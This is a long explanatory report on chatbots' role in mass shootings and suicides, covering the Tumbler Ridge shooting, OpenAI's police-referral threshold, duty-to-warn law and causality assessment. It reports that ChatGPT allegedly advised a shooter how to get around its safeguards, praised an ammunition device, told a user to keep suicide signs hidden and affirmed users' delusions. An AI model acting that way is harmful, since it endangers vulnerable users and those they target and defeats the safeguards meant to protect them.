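An attacker who has already decided to act uses a chatbot to look things up, and its answers probably change, at most, how he carries out the attack. But if his intention grew during the conversation, the replies may have helped cause the attack. In either case, the chat logs can be full of questions about weapons.

Evidence from outside the chat is the best way to tell them apart. Roberts's Discord messages and purchases, and his mother's fear of him, all point to a plan that did not depend on DeepSeek. Jaswant Singh Chail had formed his plan months before he created his Replika companion. Without such evidence, an investigator has to interpret the log carefully, because the person may have had an idea before first mentioning it there. This is especially likely with someone like Ikner, who told ChatGPT about most parts of his life.

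The questions in a chat log can help show whether the chatbot's replies influenced the person. Someone who asks only how to do something has probably already decided to do it, while someone who asks whether it would be justified, or what people would think, may still be undecided. Roberts persisted after a refusal. There is better evidence that the replies mattered when a person drops the subject after a refusal, or when his plans become more definite each time the chatbot agrees with him.

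A supermarket manager named Banham went on trial in England in September 2026. He admitted possessing a device but denied intending to injure anyone or cause damage. According to Columbia Gorge News, ChatGPT had told him that he was not paranoid and was "paying attention in a world addicted to denial". The prosecutor said Banham had accepted the chatbot's encouragement while ignoring words of caution. Banham had described himself to ChatGPT as a "prepper", someone who stockpiles supplies for a disaster, so he probably brought some of his fears to the conversation.

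The published FSU messages are mixed evidence on whether ChatGPT contributed to the shooting. Ikner was writing about suicide within weeks of the first message in the logs, which makes it unlikely that ChatGPT caused his despair. His question about McVeigh suggests that he had been thinking about mass violence for most of a year. But he could have asked about news coverage while planning the details or while still deciding whether to go through with it. The dates he obtained weapons, his searches elsewhere and anything he told other people would help show which. Some of this may come out at his trial, though jurors can convict him without deciding what ChatGPT contributed. If they convict him of murder, its influence could still come up when they consider the death penalty, because the defence may then present almost anything that might count in his favour.

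## The Tumbler Ridge shooting and when a company should alert the police

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,700 in northern British Columbia. OpenAI staff had discussed her messages eight months before the attack and argued about whether to call the police. In the Florida State University case, OpenAI says it identified the account only after the shooting.

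### What OpenAI knew in June 2025

Over several days in June 2025, Van Rootselaar described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's software flagged the account and sent it to human reviewers. About a dozen employees discussed the messages, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. The company banned the account but decided not to contact the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, later wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not found "credible and imminent planning" in what it could see at the time.

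Van Rootselaar then used a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but O'Leary wrote that the company found this account only after the attacker's name became public. By then Van Rootselaar had killed her mother and younger brother at home, and five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that she also injured about 25 people. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the shooting, according to MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*.

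Many of her exchanges with ChatGPT have already appeared in the news. The magazine Mother Jones, relying partly on unnamed sources, reported in autumn 2026 that ChatGPT had advised her on how to get around its safeguards and had called an ammunition device she made "super cute". If those exchanges came from the second account, the staff who debated her case in June 2025 could not have seen them.

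The shooter's ChatGPT logs may soon settle this. On 3 December a federal judge in California, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ordered that they be released on 8 December, except for passages about weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had asked her to keep them all sealed. Corley wrote that a central issue was how ChatGPT responded to someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues". The lawsuits are therefore about ChatGPT's replies as well as OpenAI's failure to call the police.

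### The apology and the lawsuits

Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, met OpenAI's leaders on 24 February and said he was disappointed that they had brought no substantial new safety measures, according to Bloomberg Government's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026). In the letter that followed two days later, O'Leary promised a direct line to the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. In April, Sam Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police (Turki, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*, 2026).

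Seven families sued OpenAI and Altman for negligence (The Verge, *Tumbler Ridge families are suing OpenAI*, 2026). In September, another 30 plaintiffs, including teachers and students who were at the school, announced suits in the same federal court in northern California (Chiang, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*, 2026). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits because it had left mediation, and he called its departure disgraceful (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

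The province itself sued in California on 21 September. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026). OpenAI is also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the shooting (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*, 2026).

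OpenAI has filed dozens of motions to dismiss the victims' and families' suits (Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). It argues that any case belongs in British Columbia (Proctor (2026), in *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The location matters a great deal because British Columbia's wrongful death law does not compensate relatives for grief, and its Apology Act stops plaintiffs from using an apology like Altman's as evidence of fault. The American federal rules of evidence have no such protection. Coverage up to 5 December mentions no ruling on the motions.

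The province claims that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). To win, it will need to show that a call probably would have prevented the attack. The Republic reported that Van Rootselaar had already had contact with the police over her mental health. OpenAI can argue that the police knew about her and still did not prevent the attack. The province can reply that officers who knew her history would have taken the chats more seriously. Canadian police can get a warrant to seize guns from someone who is a danger to others, so whether a call would have worked may depend on what weapons she had access to in June 2025 and whether she could have found others by February.

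### The threshold and how it has changed

In a policy reported in August 2025, OpenAI said it might refer a user to the police if reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", as quoted in TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed 'Dangerous'*. After the shooting, OpenAI said the risk also had to be credible. A threat is credible if the person seems to mean it and could carry it out, and imminent if they may do so soon.

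The second condition, imminence, is harder to defend here. The attack came about eight months after the ban, so if "imminent" means within days, Van Rootselaar's messages would not have met the condition even if every word was sincere. Requiring imminence makes sense before police break down a door, but less sense before a local officer visits a family to find out whether there are guns in the house.

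O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user planning violence may never mention a target, a weapon or a date. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. She also wrote that under the new criteria the company would refer the account it banned in June 2025. Yet OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, still sets the threshold at an "imminent and credible risk". The wording has hardly changed, so reviewers must now be accepting weaker evidence or reading "imminent" more loosely.

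OpenAI's claim that it would now report the shooter is easy to make in hindsight. The company could test it by having reviewers apply the new criteria to a few thousand old flagged accounts, with hers included but unmarked. The criteria would be impressive if reviewers referred her account and ten others, but not if they referred hers and half the rest, because that would mean the criteria had mainly become much looser.

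The first figure for referrals appeared in October 2026, when OpenAI said it had made more than 200 to law enforcement between July and September, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). Rijo notes that the company did not say which countries they went to, how many led to arrests, or how many it had made in earlier quarters. Without the earlier figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the number rose after Tumbler Ridge.

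OpenAI said the referrals were disrupting violent plots, and linked to a report about a Brazilian farmer accused of telling ChatGPT that he planned to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The man was released under electronic monitoring on 13 August after 54 days in detention. He was therefore detained in June, so his case does not seem to be one of the 200 referrals. He denies guilt, and his lawyer says OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators could not see whether the chatbot had encouraged him or whether he was answering its questions.

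OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports of suspected child exploitation for the first half of 2026, but has no figure for violence. The company has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027. It has not committed to publishing how many of the people it referred to the police turned out to be dangerous, which would be the most useful figure.

### The duty to warn

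The common law does not usually require anyone to control another person or warn others about him. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court made an exception for therapists. Prosenjit Poddar, a student, had told a psychologist at a university hospital that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who held Poddar briefly and released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her about two months later.

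The court held that when a therapist decides, or by professional standards should have decided, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, this could mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step. Calling the police had not been enough to save Tarasoff, so a call might not have prevented the Tumbler Ridge shooting either.

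California later narrowed the rule by statute, so a therapist is now liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. It isn't public whether Van Rootselaar named a person or her old school in June 2025. If she did not, even a therapist in California might have had no duty to warn anyone. Canadian law requires even less. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada allowed a psychiatrist to break a confidence when an identifiable person or group faced a clear, serious and imminent danger, but did not require him to.

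The duty in *Tarasoff* came from the relationship between therapist and patient. A therapist is trained to judge danger, meets the patient, and may be able to change the treatment or seek to have the patient committed to hospital. OpenAI has none of these advantages, and most of its users have not come to it for care. Courts have been reluctant to extend the duty to internet companies. In *Godwin v. Facebook* (2020), an Ohio appeal court rejected a suit by the family of a man whose killer had announced his intentions on Facebook shortly beforehand. The court found no special relationship obliging Facebook to warn anyone.

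The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs have a better case than the Godwin family for two reasons. OpenAI's staff had discussed the messages, and the plaintiffs can argue that by setting up a team to find dangerous users, the company took on a duty to do so carefully. But under this argument, a company could avoid the duty by never looking for such users. A court could prevent this by asking what a careful company would have noticed, but every chatbot company would then have to monitor its users.

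The plaintiffs' other advantage is that ChatGPT replied to Van Rootselaar, whereas Facebook only displayed what a user had posted. A defendant who helped to create a danger can owe a duty to the people it threatens, even without a special relationship. If the plaintiffs can show from the logs that ChatGPT encouraged her, they may not need to rely on *Tarasoff*.

### Why most alarms would be false

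Even a very accurate detector would produce mostly false alarms, because attackers are so rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot has 800 million users and that 80 of them will carry out an attack within a year. A detector that catches 99 per cent of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else would flag about 79 attackers and about 800,000 other users. Roughly one flag in 10,000 would be right. If the company sent every flag to the police, the police would get more than 2,000 a day.

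Human review makes referrals much more accurate. Suppose reviewers correctly dismiss 99 per cent of the false flags but wrongly dismiss 10 per cent of the true ones. They would then refer 71 attackers and 8,000 other people, so about one referral in 110 would be correct. At ten minutes each, 800,000 reviews would take about 133,000 hours a year. That is the work of fewer than 70 full-time staff, which a large company can afford.

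The company could also narrow the first filter, for example by flagging people only after they describe violence repeatedly and mention a real place. Suppose this filter flags one innocent user in 100,000 but catches only 60 per cent of attackers. The table shows the results for each filter, with and without the same human review.

| Design | Attackers flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are right | Attackers missed |
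|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad filter | 79 | 800,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| Broad filter and review | 71 | 8,000 | 1 in 110 | 9 |
| Narrow filter | 48 | 8,000 | 1 in 170 | 32 |
| Narrow filter and review | 43 | 80 | 1 in 3 | 37 |

With the narrow filter and human review, about a third of referrals are correct, but the company misses nearly half of the attackers. The calculation also overstates the benefit of human review because it assumes that reviewers and the software make different mistakes. If the software wrongly flags a novelist's violent scenes, a tired reviewer may make the same mistake.

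OpenAI's 200 referrals a quarter would come to about 800 a year, more than the 123 flags from the strictest design in the table but far fewer than the 8,000 from the broad filter with review. This comparison doesn't measure OpenAI's accuracy, and the company's real referrals include threats and stalking as well as planned attacks. But the comparison suggests that OpenAI discards nearly everything its software flags.

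The calculation is weaker as a defence of what OpenAI did in June 2025. By the time a dozen employees were arguing about Van Rootselaar, the software had flagged her account and at least one round of human review had escalated it. The relevant odds were those for accounts that reached the same stage, not for everyone the software flagged. Calling the police about every such account would have been a small burden on them if staff debated 50 accounts a year, but not if they debated 50,000. OpenAI has this number and could publish it.

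### Arguments over reporting more

The best argument for reporting more people is that attackers often reveal their plans beforehand. In 2002 the US Secret Service and Department of Education published a study of 37 school attacks. In 81 per cent of them, at least one other person, usually a friend or schoolmate, had known that the attacker was thinking about or planning it. If a teenager confides in a chatbot instead, the company may be the only one that knows.

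A ban without a report is also a poor compromise. It shows the user that someone has noticed and ends the company's view of that account, without alerting anyone who could help. Van Rootselaar opened another account after being banned. A ban does keep the company from providing more assistance, and it may be the right response to a spammer, but it does little to stop someone who is dangerous offline.

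The usual objection to a lower threshold is privacy. People tell chatbots about their marriages, illnesses and worst thoughts, and more strangers would read these conversations. A referral that seems reasonable in Canada could also be disastrous in a country where the police treat political anger as a threat, and OpenAI does not say which police forces receive its referrals.

OpenAI raised a different objection after the shooting, telling the Globe and Mail that referring users to the police too often could distress a young person if officers arrived unannounced, according to Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. The danger is real, even if the objection sounds self-serving from a company explaining why it did not report a future mass murderer. Police visits can also cause worse harm than distress. In June 2020 a police officer in New Brunswick shot and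 killed 26-year-old Chantel Moore after going to her home to check on her wellbeing.

How much this objection matters depends on how often referrals are right. Suppose a visit to a real attacker prevents the attack half the time, each attack would kill five people, and one visit in a thousand ends in a death. These numbers are also invented. If one referral in 10,000 is right, the policy would be reckless, because it takes 4,000 visits to save one life and those visits cause four deaths. If one in 110 is right, the policy would be clearly worthwhile, because it takes 44 visits to save a life and the visits cause about one death for every 23 lives saved.

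A third worry is that people will stop confiding. Someone with violent thoughts who expects the chatbot to call the police may say nothing, and then nobody can calm him down or notice the danger. Some evidence for this comes from therapy. Griffin Edwards compared American states that adopted duty-to-warn laws at different times and estimated in 2014 that mandatory laws raised homicides by about 5 per cent. He suggested that patients might hide their thoughts or that therapists might avoid dangerous patients. Other differences between the states could explain the result, and people may not treat a chatbot as they treat a therapist. But the finding is a reason to measure whether users become more guarded before assuming that more reporting saves lives.

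Some of these harms come from assuming that a company must either stay silent or have an armed officer sent. American law already requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material they find to a national clearinghouse, which passes the reports on to the police. A similar body for threats could employ psychologists, check whether a person has access to weapons, and contact a school or a parent first. Parents would not always be the right people to tell, since Van Rootselaar killed her mother. The body would have to work quickly, and it would collect a great deal of sensitive information about people who had done nothing. Still, it seems a better first contact than an emergency line in cases like hers, where there are months to act and a possible danger to a whole school.

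### The alleged stalker's account

A woman suing OpenAI in California as Jane Doe alleges that ChatGPT fed the delusions of a man who was stalking her. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*, OpenAI had deactivated his account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. She says a human safety team reviewed the account the next day, including a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and logs naming people he was targeting, and restored his access. She accuses OpenAI of failing to warn anyone he had named.

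If her account is right, this case is closer to *Tarasoff* than Tumbler Ridge is, at least on what is public so far. The logs contained names, so OpenAI could have warned the people at risk directly, without guessing who they were or sending police to the man's door. But a company that contacts strangers to say a user has written about them may be wrong, and the user may retaliate.

In April 2026 a court ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account blocked. Judges can grant such orders early in a lawsuit, on limited evidence, when waiting would be risky, so the order is not a finding that OpenAI harmed Doe. It put almost no burden on the company. The man lost access to one chatbot, which is a much smaller intrusion than a police visit.

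Doe could ask for this order because she was alive and knew whom she feared. The families in Tumbler Ridge had no reason to go to court before the shooting because they did not know about the chats. The order also has the same weakness as OpenAI's ban in June 2025, since a blocked user can open another account or use another company's chatbot. The order reduces the chance that ChatGPT will make the man worse, but Doe still needs someone to tell her if he threatens her again.

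## Judging whether a chatbot contributed to a particular death

The evidence in these cases is so uneven that it is hard to say whether ChatGPT's role in Adam Raine's death is better supported than its role in Suzanne Adams's. Drug regulators have a similar problem with reports of patients who took a medicine and then fell ill or died. To compare the reports, they ask the same few questions about each one.

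### How regulators judge a suspected drug reaction

The most common methods are the WHO-UMC categories and the Naranjo scale, according to Manjhi, Singh and Kumar (2024), in *Causality, Severity, Preventability and Predictability Assessments Scales for Adverse Drug Reactions*. The World Health Organization (WHO) and its monitoring centre in Uppsala, Sweden, produced the WHO-UMC categories, which rank reports by how likely it is that the drug caused the illness:

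- Certain: the timing fits, no disease or other drug can explain the illness, and it eased when the patient stopped taking the drug. If necessary, it also came back when the patient took the drug again.
- Probable: the timing fits, other explanations are unlikely, and the illness eased after the patient stopped.
- Possible: the timing fits, but a disease or another drug could also explain the illness.
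- Unlikely: the timing makes a link improbable, and there are other plausible explanations.

Assessors call a report "conditional" if they need more data or are still examining it, and "unassessable" if the information is too poor to judge and nobody can add to it.

Pharmacologists in Toronto published the Naranjo scale in 1981. NIDDK's *LiverTox*, a US government reference work, gives its ten questions and scoring rules. Each answer scores between −1 and 2 points. Some questions ask whether the reaction began after the patient took the drug, eased when they stopped, and returned when they started again. Another asks about alternative causes. A total of 9 or more rates the link between drug and reaction as definite, 5 to 8 as probable, 1 to 4 as possible, and anything lower as doubtful.

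Even for drugs, these methods seldom give a firm answer. In *Comparison of agreement and rational uses of the WHO and Naranjo* (2015), two pharmacologists in India applied both methods to 200 reports and rated none certain and none unlikely. They rated 134 reports probable and 42 possible under both methods, and the other 24 probable on the Naranjo scale but only possible under WHO-UMC.

### Which questions still work for a conversation

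Timing is easier to establish for a chatbot than for most drugs, because every message has a timestamp. But all these deaths came after the person started using the chatbot, so it is more useful to establish when the intention or delusion began than when the person died. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that risk in chatbot use tends to build over days or weeks and rarely appears at a single tipping point. If so, an assessor should trace how the person's plans changed over the whole log instead of looking for one reply that caused the death.

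The question about other explanations also applies to chatbots, but NIDDK's instructions include an important qualification: "A risk or susceptibility factor is not an alternative cause." A diagnosis of depression alone doesn't show which of these the depression was. It was a susceptibility factor if it made the person more vulnerable to a chatbot's encouragement, and an alternative cause if it would have led to the same death without the chatbot.

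This distinction can decide the result. A suicide after months of chatbot use gets 2 points on the Naranjo scale because it came after the use began, and 1 more because there is objective evidence of the death. If depression alone could have caused the suicide, the case loses a point and totals 2, or "possible". If a thorough investigation rules out every alternative cause, the case gains 2 points and totals 5, or "probable".

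The questions about stopping and starting again cannot apply to a death. They can apply to what came before it, if someone's suicidal thoughts or delusions eased during a break from the chatbot and returned afterwards. Sewell Setzer had such a break when his parents took his phone, but it cut him off from everything else on the phone too. Four of Naranjo's questions, on recovery, recurrence, placebos and toxic levels in the blood, account for 5 of the 13 available points. Without them a death can score at most 8, one short of "definite". (The rules can waive the recurrence test when a drug's effect is already well known, but the link between chatbots and suicide is not.)

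A known mechanism is the hardest criterion to judge. WHO's *Causality assessment of an adverse event following immunization (AEFI)* (2019), a manual on illnesses that follow vaccination, separates whether a vaccine can cause an illness ("Can it?") from whether it did so in a particular person ("Did it?"). If the general question has no clear answer, the individual one often has none either. The general answer is incomplete for chatbots. Moore and colleagues found that chatbots sometimes encouraged people who had expressed suicidal or violent thoughts, but did not establish how often the encouragement changed what anyone did.

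Occasionally there is direct proof. WHO gives the example of a patient who develops meningitis after a mumps vaccination and whose spinal fluid contains the vaccine strain of the virus. A conversation can provide similar evidence if the person acts on something that only the chatbot could have told him. If Gemini invented the mission near Miami's airport, as Jonathan Gavalas's father alleges, then his son's drive there is strong evidence that its replies affected what he did, but weaker evidence that they contributed to his suicide three days later.

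### Five cases compared

The table applies these questions to five cases, using the WHO-UMC labels loosely. The verdicts cover contribution, not legal liability. The row on Florida State University (FSU) assumes that Phoenix Ikner was the gunman, although he has pleaded not guilty.

| Case | Alleged way of contributing | Evidence available | Strongest rival explanation | What would change the verdict | Verdict |
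|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sewell Setzer | Encouragement, isolation, failure to act on a warning | Excerpts that his mother's lawyers chose, without the message they thought most important | A mood disorder, and distress at losing his phone | The missing message, and his earlier chats about suicide | Possible |
| Adam Raine | Information, encouragement, isolation, failure to act on a warning | Long excerpts from his parents, and OpenAI's answer based on the same log | Suicidal thoughts from years before he used ChatGPT | The full log, showing whether his plans firmed up after particular replies | Possible, close to probable |
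| Stein-Erik Soelberg (his mother's death) | Confirming a delusion | Chats that he chose to post, perhaps none from his last days | Severe earlier troubles, and an illness that could have turned him against his mother anyway | The unpublished chats, and the date he first suspected her | Possible |
| FSU shooting | Information | A journalist's selection from more than 13,000 messages | A plan of his own, using facts he could find elsewhere | When he obtained weapons, and what he already knew about the building | Possible, but weak |
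| Tumbler Ridge shooting | Failure to act on a warning, perhaps also encouragement and information | OpenAI's account of the ban, and press reports about the chats | Police already knew of her and might not have stopped her | The logs due on 8 December, and police records about guns | Conditional |

The Raine case is the strongest because several of the quoted replies concern the act itself. For example, if ChatGPT had not asked Adam to keep the signs of his plan hidden, his family might have had a chance to intervene. "Probable" would still be too strong, because the WHO-UMC criteria require other explanations to be unlikely, and Adam's history is a serious alternative explanation.

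In four of the five cases, there were signs of trouble before the chatbot could have had much effect. Adam and Soelberg had long histories of trouble, Ikner wrote about suicide within weeks of the first messages in the logs, and Jesse Van Rootselaar had been in contact with the police over her mental health. The exception is Setzer, whose mother dates his decline to the months after he downloaded the app, though no clinician examined the connection while he was alive.

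The cases differ most in how much had to happen between the chatbot's part and the death. Sewell and Adam read the replies and then died by their own actions. Soelberg had to believe what ChatGPT told him about his mother and then decide to kill her. At Tumbler Ridge, a call from OpenAI would have helped only if other people had acted on it. Suppose three steps each had a 70 per cent chance: the police responding seriously, the police then removing any guns, and the shooter not finding others by February. The chance of all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent. The true figure could be higher, because a police visit might also have led to treatment.

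### What suicide research knows about causes

Suicide researchers seldom expect to find a single cause. Kivelä, Fried and colleagues (2024), in *Examining contemporaneous and temporal associations of real-time suicidal ideation using network analysis*, describe suicidal thoughts as the result of many risk factors that interact over time. They followed 82 people who were having such thoughts, asking them four times a day for three weeks about feelings such as hopelessness, loneliness, anxiety and being a burden to others.

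Researchers are also poor at predicting who will die. *Suicide risk assessment* (Teismann, Janssen and Heering, 2026) reviews a meta-analysis of 37 studies in which researchers combined several factors to sort psychiatric patients by risk. Over about five years, 5.5 per cent of the high-risk patients died by suicide, compared with 0.9 per cent of the others. Most high-risk patients therefore did not die by suicide, and 44 per cent of the patients who did had not been classed as high-risk. Prediction is difficult mainly because suicide is rare, even among people at high risk, but also because many people tell nobody about their suicidal thoughts.

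Crises can also be short. *Mapping the timescale of suicidal thinking* (2023) estimated that a severe state of suicidal desire lasted 9.5 hours when researchers asked questions on the usual schedule, but 1.4 hours when they asked much more often. A chatbot reply that makes things worse, or a friend who happens to call, could matter a great deal in such a short period.

*Etiopathogenesis of Suicide* argues that suicide is not usually impulsive, that people who die by it have often thought about it for weeks, months or years, and that impulsive attempts tend to be less lethal. Even so, someone can plan for months and be in acute danger for only a few hours, so an assessor has to consider both the chatbot's replies that shaped the plan and those that came during the crisis.

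This research weakens OpenAI's argument from Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts. Teismann and colleagues discuss a study of more than 80,000 people in which 99.7 per cent of those who had such thoughts almost every day did not die by suicide over four years. A history of suicidal thoughts is therefore poor evidence that someone would have died at a particular time anyway. Adam's four attempts are much better evidence that he was in danger, but they came after ChatGPT had allegedly begun discussing methods with him, so the conversations may have partly caused them. His parents face a similar difficulty, because nobody can be confident that he would have lived without the conversations.

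### Why unpredictability doesn't clear the chatbot

*Before We Blame AI For Suicide*, an article on the technology blog Techdirt, argues that the uncertainty is a reason not to blame chatbots. It says psychiatrists often cannot tell that their own patients are about to die, so people who name a chatbot as the cause in a lawsuit are claiming to know something the experts do not. It also says that blaming a chatbot amounts to claiming that the person's hopelessness "would simply have evaporated" without the chatbot's replies.

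This sets too high a standard for a cause. Something can contribute to a death without being enough to produce it alone and without being a good predictor of it. Most drunk drivers get home safely, and nobody can predict which of them will kill someone. After a crash, investigators can still use a blood test and the marks on the road, and consider what a sober driver would probably have done, to conclude that alcohol contributed to it.

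A chatbot meets the but-for test if, without it, the person would not have died when they did, even if they would still have felt hopeless. Someone might get through a crisis of an hour or two and be just as unhappy the next morning, but alive and able to get help. Techdirt also concedes that chatbots can make things worse for someone already in crisis, which is one way of contributing to a death.

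To show that a chatbot contributed to a death, a family needs evidence of what the chatbot replied and how the person responded. The article is right that using a chatbot before a death is not enough evidence on its own.

### Interviews, hindsight and chat logs

Investigators usually study a suicide through a psychological autopsy, in which they interview relatives and friends, often with standard questionnaires, and compare their answers with medical and other records. The psychologist Edwin Shneidman developed the method to help classify suspicious deaths, and researchers later used it to study why people kill themselves. *Psychological autopsy studies of suicide* (2003) calls it the "most direct technique currently available" for linking earlier events to a suicide.

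Its main weakness is that the witnesses already know how the person died. Kaya, Erdem and colleagues (2026), in *The epistemology of death*, warn that grief, guilt and social expectations shape what relatives remember, and that people reinterpret earlier behaviour in the light of the death. They also note that there is no universally accepted procedure, so the result can depend on who investigates. *Differences between children and adolescents who commit suicide and their peers*, which relied on interviews with parents, describes two risks. Parents may forget or deny problems because they want to remember a child well, or they may accept a diagnosis of depression because it helps explain the death. Blaming a chatbot could also help a family explain a death, whether or not the chatbot was at fault.

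Investigators reading a chat log are prone to the same hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable once it has happened. ChatGPT's remark to Adam about an "escape hatch" is chilling to anyone who knows that he died four months later. It might attract much less attention in the log of a teenager who recovered.

Chat logs solve part of the problem with interviews, because nobody has to remember what was written. They can also contain things that no relative could report. Sophie Rottenberg, who died at 29, had told ChatGPT, but not her therapist, parents or best friend, about her suicidal thoughts, according to *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026).

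But a chat log records almost all of a person's conversations with the chatbot and very little of the rest of their life. Even if Adam used ChatGPT for nearly four hours a day, as his parents say, there is no transcript of the other twenty. A cruel remark at school or a kind one at dinner appears in the log only if he mentioned it, and then only as he described it. An investigator who reads thousands of the chatbot's replies and little else may therefore overestimate its influence. The log can also bias the judgment in the company's favour, since people tell chatbots about old illnesses and quarrels that a defence lawyer can use as evidence of other causes.

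News coverage has the same imbalance. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (2026) examined 71 articles about 36 cases. The evidence was mostly chat logs or screenshots, and only one article relied mainly on police or medical records. Only four articles explicitly mentioned another explanation for what happened.

A fairer investigation would put the chats on a single timeline with text messages, web searches, school and medical records, and what friends remember. To reduce hindsight bias, researchers could compare suicides with accidental deaths, as the study of children and adolescents did. They could collect chat logs from both groups, remove anything that reveals how the person died, and ask clinicians to rate the chatbot's replies. If the clinicians found as much encouragement and isolation in the accident victims' logs, such replies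 would be weak evidence of why the others killed themselves.

### Answers for courts, coroners, regulators and researchers

An American civil court has to reach a verdict on each claim, usually by deciding whether it is more likely than not to be true. Research on groups can meet this standard alone only if the effect is large. Suppose a certain kind of chatbot use raised the risk of suicide among depressed teenagers from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000 a year, and never prevented a death. Two out of three deaths among these users would not have happened without it, so each family could say that this was probably true of their own child's death. If the risk rose only to 1.5 in 1,000, every family would lose on those figures alone, even though the chatbot had contributed to a third of the deaths. Evidence from the teenager's own chat log could still raise or lower the probability enough to change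 the verdict.

A coroner in England and Wales also decides what is more likely than not, but may not rule on anyone's legal liability. The coroner determines how the person died and can name several causes. In 2022 a London coroner, Andrew Walker, found that 14-year-old Molly Russell had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content. He said the content had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way". A coroner could make a similar finding about a chatbot without deciding whether it was a defective product. Coroners can also write to a company or a government department about dangers they discover, even when it is unclear whether those dangers caused the death.

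Regulators can act without settling any individual case. According to WHO, American authorities licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes diarrhoea, in 1998. Trials had found no statistically significant serious side effects, but some vaccinated infants then developed a blocked bowel. Investigators established that vaccinated infants were at higher risk, without having to determine which infants would have fallen ill anyway, and in October 1999 an official committee stopped recommending the vaccine. A regulator of chatbots could demand data from a company or order tests on the basis of several "possible" deaths, and require stronger evidence for a ban or a redesign.

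Researchers can estimate how many deaths chatbots contributed to without settling any single case. If careful assessors put the chance that a chatbot had contributed at 30 per cent for each of 40 deaths, the best estimate would be that chatbots contributed to 12 of them. None of the 40 families could win in court on a 30 per cent chance. The estimate depends on the assessors' judgement, and nobody has yet checked whether people can judge such chances accurately from chat logs.

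## Whether chatbots change the number of suicides

Investigating individual deaths can show, at best, how many people a chatbot harmed. If a chatbot talks someone out of an attempt, there is no death to investigate. To learn whether chatbots raise or lower the total number of suicides, researchers have to compare large groups of people. They also need to know how many users are at risk of suicide and how many would die by suicide even without using a chatbot.

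### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

The best-known figures on users in danger come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025). The company estimated that 0.15 per cent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07 per cent show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the Australian Psychological Society put the numbers at 1.2 million and 560,000 people. Some people are in both groups.

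OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of these conversations, asked outside clinicians to review them, and estimated how much of ChatGPT's real traffic fit them. It did not publish its detection system's error rate, but acknowledged that finding a useful share of the real cases means accepting some false positives. If the system wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, that would be 400,000 people, a third of the 1.2 million. The system would also miss people who only hint at a plan, so the true number could be higher or lower. OpenAI called the analysis initial and warned that the estimates might change significantly.

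*Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* cites a survey in which 5.2 per cent of American adults reported serious thoughts of suicide in 2022. That figure covers a year and OpenAI's 0.15 per cent covers a week, so the two can't be compared directly. The share of users who have these conversations over a year could be anywhere from 0.15 per cent, if the same people have them every week, to 7.8 per cent, if different people do each week. OpenAI could work out which end of that range is closer to the truth, but it has published only the weekly figure.

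The company does not appear to have updated the estimate. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a November study of people with suicidal thoughts who use chatbots for support, still relies on it. ChatGPT has since grown to 1.2 billion weekly users, a number that Sacra, a company research firm, attributes to an OpenAI product lead. If the share has stayed the same, 1.8 million people a week now have such conversations.

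### How many users would die anyway

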